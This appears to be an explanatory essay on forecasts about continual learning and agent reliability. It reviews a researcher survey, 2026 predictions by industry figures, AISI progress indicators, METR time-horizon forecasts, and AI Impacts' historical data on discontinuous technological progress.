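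### A small survey of safety researchers

Subramani and Arike surveyed AI safety researchers in 2026 for their series on continual learning. Ten people replied, one of whom didn't want their own answers made public, and many skipped some questions.

Five of the seven survey respondents who answered thought there was less than a 50% chance that continually learning agents would be widespread within three years, and three of them put the chance below 30%. But four of six thought there was more than a 50% chance that the first transformative AI would be a continual learner. The survey defined transformative AI as AI that can independently do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.

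These majorities mean little because the group is so small. If one of the four had answered differently on transformative AI, the group would have split evenly. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart.

Respondents' comments show that the forecasts depended on the wording. One respondent gave widespread agents a 40% chance but would have given about 65% to working prototypes held back by problems such as cost, reliability or security. On this view, agents may have to become more reliable before companies let them learn on the job, whereas Patel hopes that learning on the job will make them more useful. Another respondent thought continual learning might be much closer than assumed in the survey, because agents inside AI companies may already share a lot through code and skill files.

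### Predictions for 2026

In December 2025, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer reports that the prediction made some people wonder whether Anthropic's researchers knew something others didn't.

Douglas didn't say what would count as satisfying. By Patel's standard, the prediction failed. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (April 2026) states that most deployed AI systems still don't learn from experience after training. *Continual Learning in Transition*, an August 2026 survey, finds no complete theory of how a model should learn together with its memory, skills and tools. A company could build a good product without such a theory, but the best system tested on *Continual Learning Bench* learned almost nothing in half of the benchmark's fields. Douglas was arguably right if agents that keep useful notes count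 as satisfying, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all now offer them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made an even vaguer remark in the summer of 2025. He said there was some evidence that continual learning was "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems". He gave no date and didn't define success, so nothing that happened in 2026 could have proved him wrong. In February 2026 he told the columnist Ross Douthat that he doubted continual learning was necessary, though he added that nobody knew yet. He also suggested that leaving it out might be one way to make AI safe. If developers left it out for that reason, its absence would be weak evidence of how hard it is.

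Mowshowitz predicted in February 2026 that skills and context would be the main solution to continual learning and "plenty good enough", and that this would be clear within the year. He was largely right about the method, since agents now learn mostly through notes and skills.

People still disagree about whether this is good enough, though. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a blog essay, suggests that notes don't work very well yet because models are bad at writing and using them. To write a useful note, a model has to distinguish information in its context from information in its weights, and guess how a fresh copy will interpret the note. ChatGPT, for example, has saved many irrelevant memories. If Mowshowitz meant twelve months, the deadline for his prediction is February 2027.

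Patel predicted that in 2026 AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress. The personal agents released that autumn fit his prediction if saved notes count as continual learning, but companies can use the term for products that don't learn continually.

Douglas and Bricken made the most testable prediction. They told Patel in 2025 that by the end of 2026, a user would be able to tell a reliable computer-using agent "Go do my taxes", and it would collect the receipts, chase missing invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and file the form. Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI would do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week.

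The closest evidence comes from ShellBench, the test of personal assistants. Even GPT-6 Astra completed fewer than half of the tasks three times in a row. Preparing a tax return is a different job, and the user would approve the doubtful items, but this result suggests that agents were not yet reliable enough for such work by November.

### What would count as progress?

In *Understanding AI Trajectories*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues (2025) used interviews, published research and a workshop to choose eight indicators of progress towards AI that could do most mental work. One of them is continual learning after deployment.

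AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (October 2025) reports that some experts thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be impossible without continual learning. The summary suggests watching for models that adapt their own weights to new knowledge, especially outside laboratory demonstrations. Cursor's live training of Composer partly fits this description, but engineers run the training and the model doesn't choose what to learn.

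AISI lists reliability separately from continual learning, so an agent could improve at one without the other. It suggests tracking reliability with tests of long chains of reasoning and of invented facts. Most of the experts AISI interviewed believed that larger language models would be enough to reach AGI, so their views may not represent the whole field.

The summary also includes a forecast that agents would manage month-long tasks by 2030 if the length of task they complete in half of their attempts kept doubling every seven months. The doubling time has since fallen to about four months. At that pace, agents that can now do week-long tasks would reach month-long tasks in about eight months.

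### Forecasts of reliability

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more precise predictions. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction) and members of the public to predict METR's 80% time horizon. The table gives the median answers.

| Group | 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 |
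|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2030 | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 3.5 hours |
| Public | 2037 | 3 hours |

The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes (about four hours in other reports). In less than three weeks, the longest horizon had grown by most or all of the amount that the forecasters expected by December.

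The end-of-year forecasts were probably too low. News reports in November gave the newest models a time horizon of a working week. If that is their 50% horizon, their 80% horizon is probably between four and eight hours, because METR's earlier 50% horizons were roughly five to ten times as long as its 80% horizons.

The experts' date of 2030 for an eight-hour horizon also looks late. Going from Mythos's 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, which would take five and a half months at the recent pace and less than ten months at the old pace of seven months per doubling. Progress would have to slow sharply for the horizon to take until 2030 to reach eight hours.

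Forecasts of what agents can do at least half the time have risen too. In early 2026, a METR researcher wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. The November results suggest this was right. But the same researcher noted that reliability lagged far behind. Of 19 programming tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

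An agent with an eight-hour horizon at 80% success still fails one in five eight-hour tasks. If its risk of failure is constant throughout a task, its 99% horizon would be about 22 minutes. If the risk falls as the task goes on, following a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, the 99% horizon would be less than three minutes. If horizons then kept doubling every four months, the 99% horizon would reach eight hours in about 1.5 years in the first case and 2.5 years in the second. These figures are rough, as are all estimates of 99% horizons.

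Forecasters also disagree about how reliable an agent has to be. Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, expects AI to replace a leading company's programmers sooner than one of his co-authors does, partly because he thinks a less reliable agent would be enough.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts evidently think a reliable agent for software tasks would still be far from AGI. They gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2050 if that happens. Their definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

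### How often do technologies jump ahead?

Patel expects a sharp jump in the value of AI once it can learn on the job. To find out how often technologies make such jumps, the research group AI Impacts looked at 38 historical trends, such as the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the power of explosives. It measured the size of each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) found clear jumps of more than a century's progress in 32% of the trends it examined. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) traces these jumps to ten events. For instance, nuclear weapons put the energy released per kilogram of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of its trend.

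The share for technology in general is probably much lower, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. A separate, rougher count of 50 technologies gave about 8%. Even in the selected trends, such jumps occurred about once per thousand years of data, or about a 1% chance per trend in any decade. Computer chess ratings had no jump of even ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018.

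These figures are weaker evidence about AI agents than they seem, because the test is much harder to meet when a technology is improving quickly. If task horizons double every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or about a billionfold increase. A new learning method that raised an agent's horizon overnight from three hours to 192 would overturn every reliability forecast above, but it would count as only two years of progress.

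Some of the trends changed speed after a breakthrough, which is closer to what people mean by a threshold. The doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 soon after the invention of the printing press. But a new technology caused that change, and there is no sign that an old one had passed some level of reliability.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also considers whether AI progress might jump because AI is so easy to copy. The group replies that all software is easy to copy, and that a new program usually replaces a slightly worse one that already has many copies. The same reply applies to Patel's pooled learning if weaker versions come first, as he expects.

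The group also doubts that AI will improve itself explosively, because feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast and far enough to dominate. It wrote that it could find the argument strong if quantitative models of the feedback suggested very fast growth. Cunningham and colleagues have since built a quantitative model of the feedback in AI research, and they estimate that the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself.
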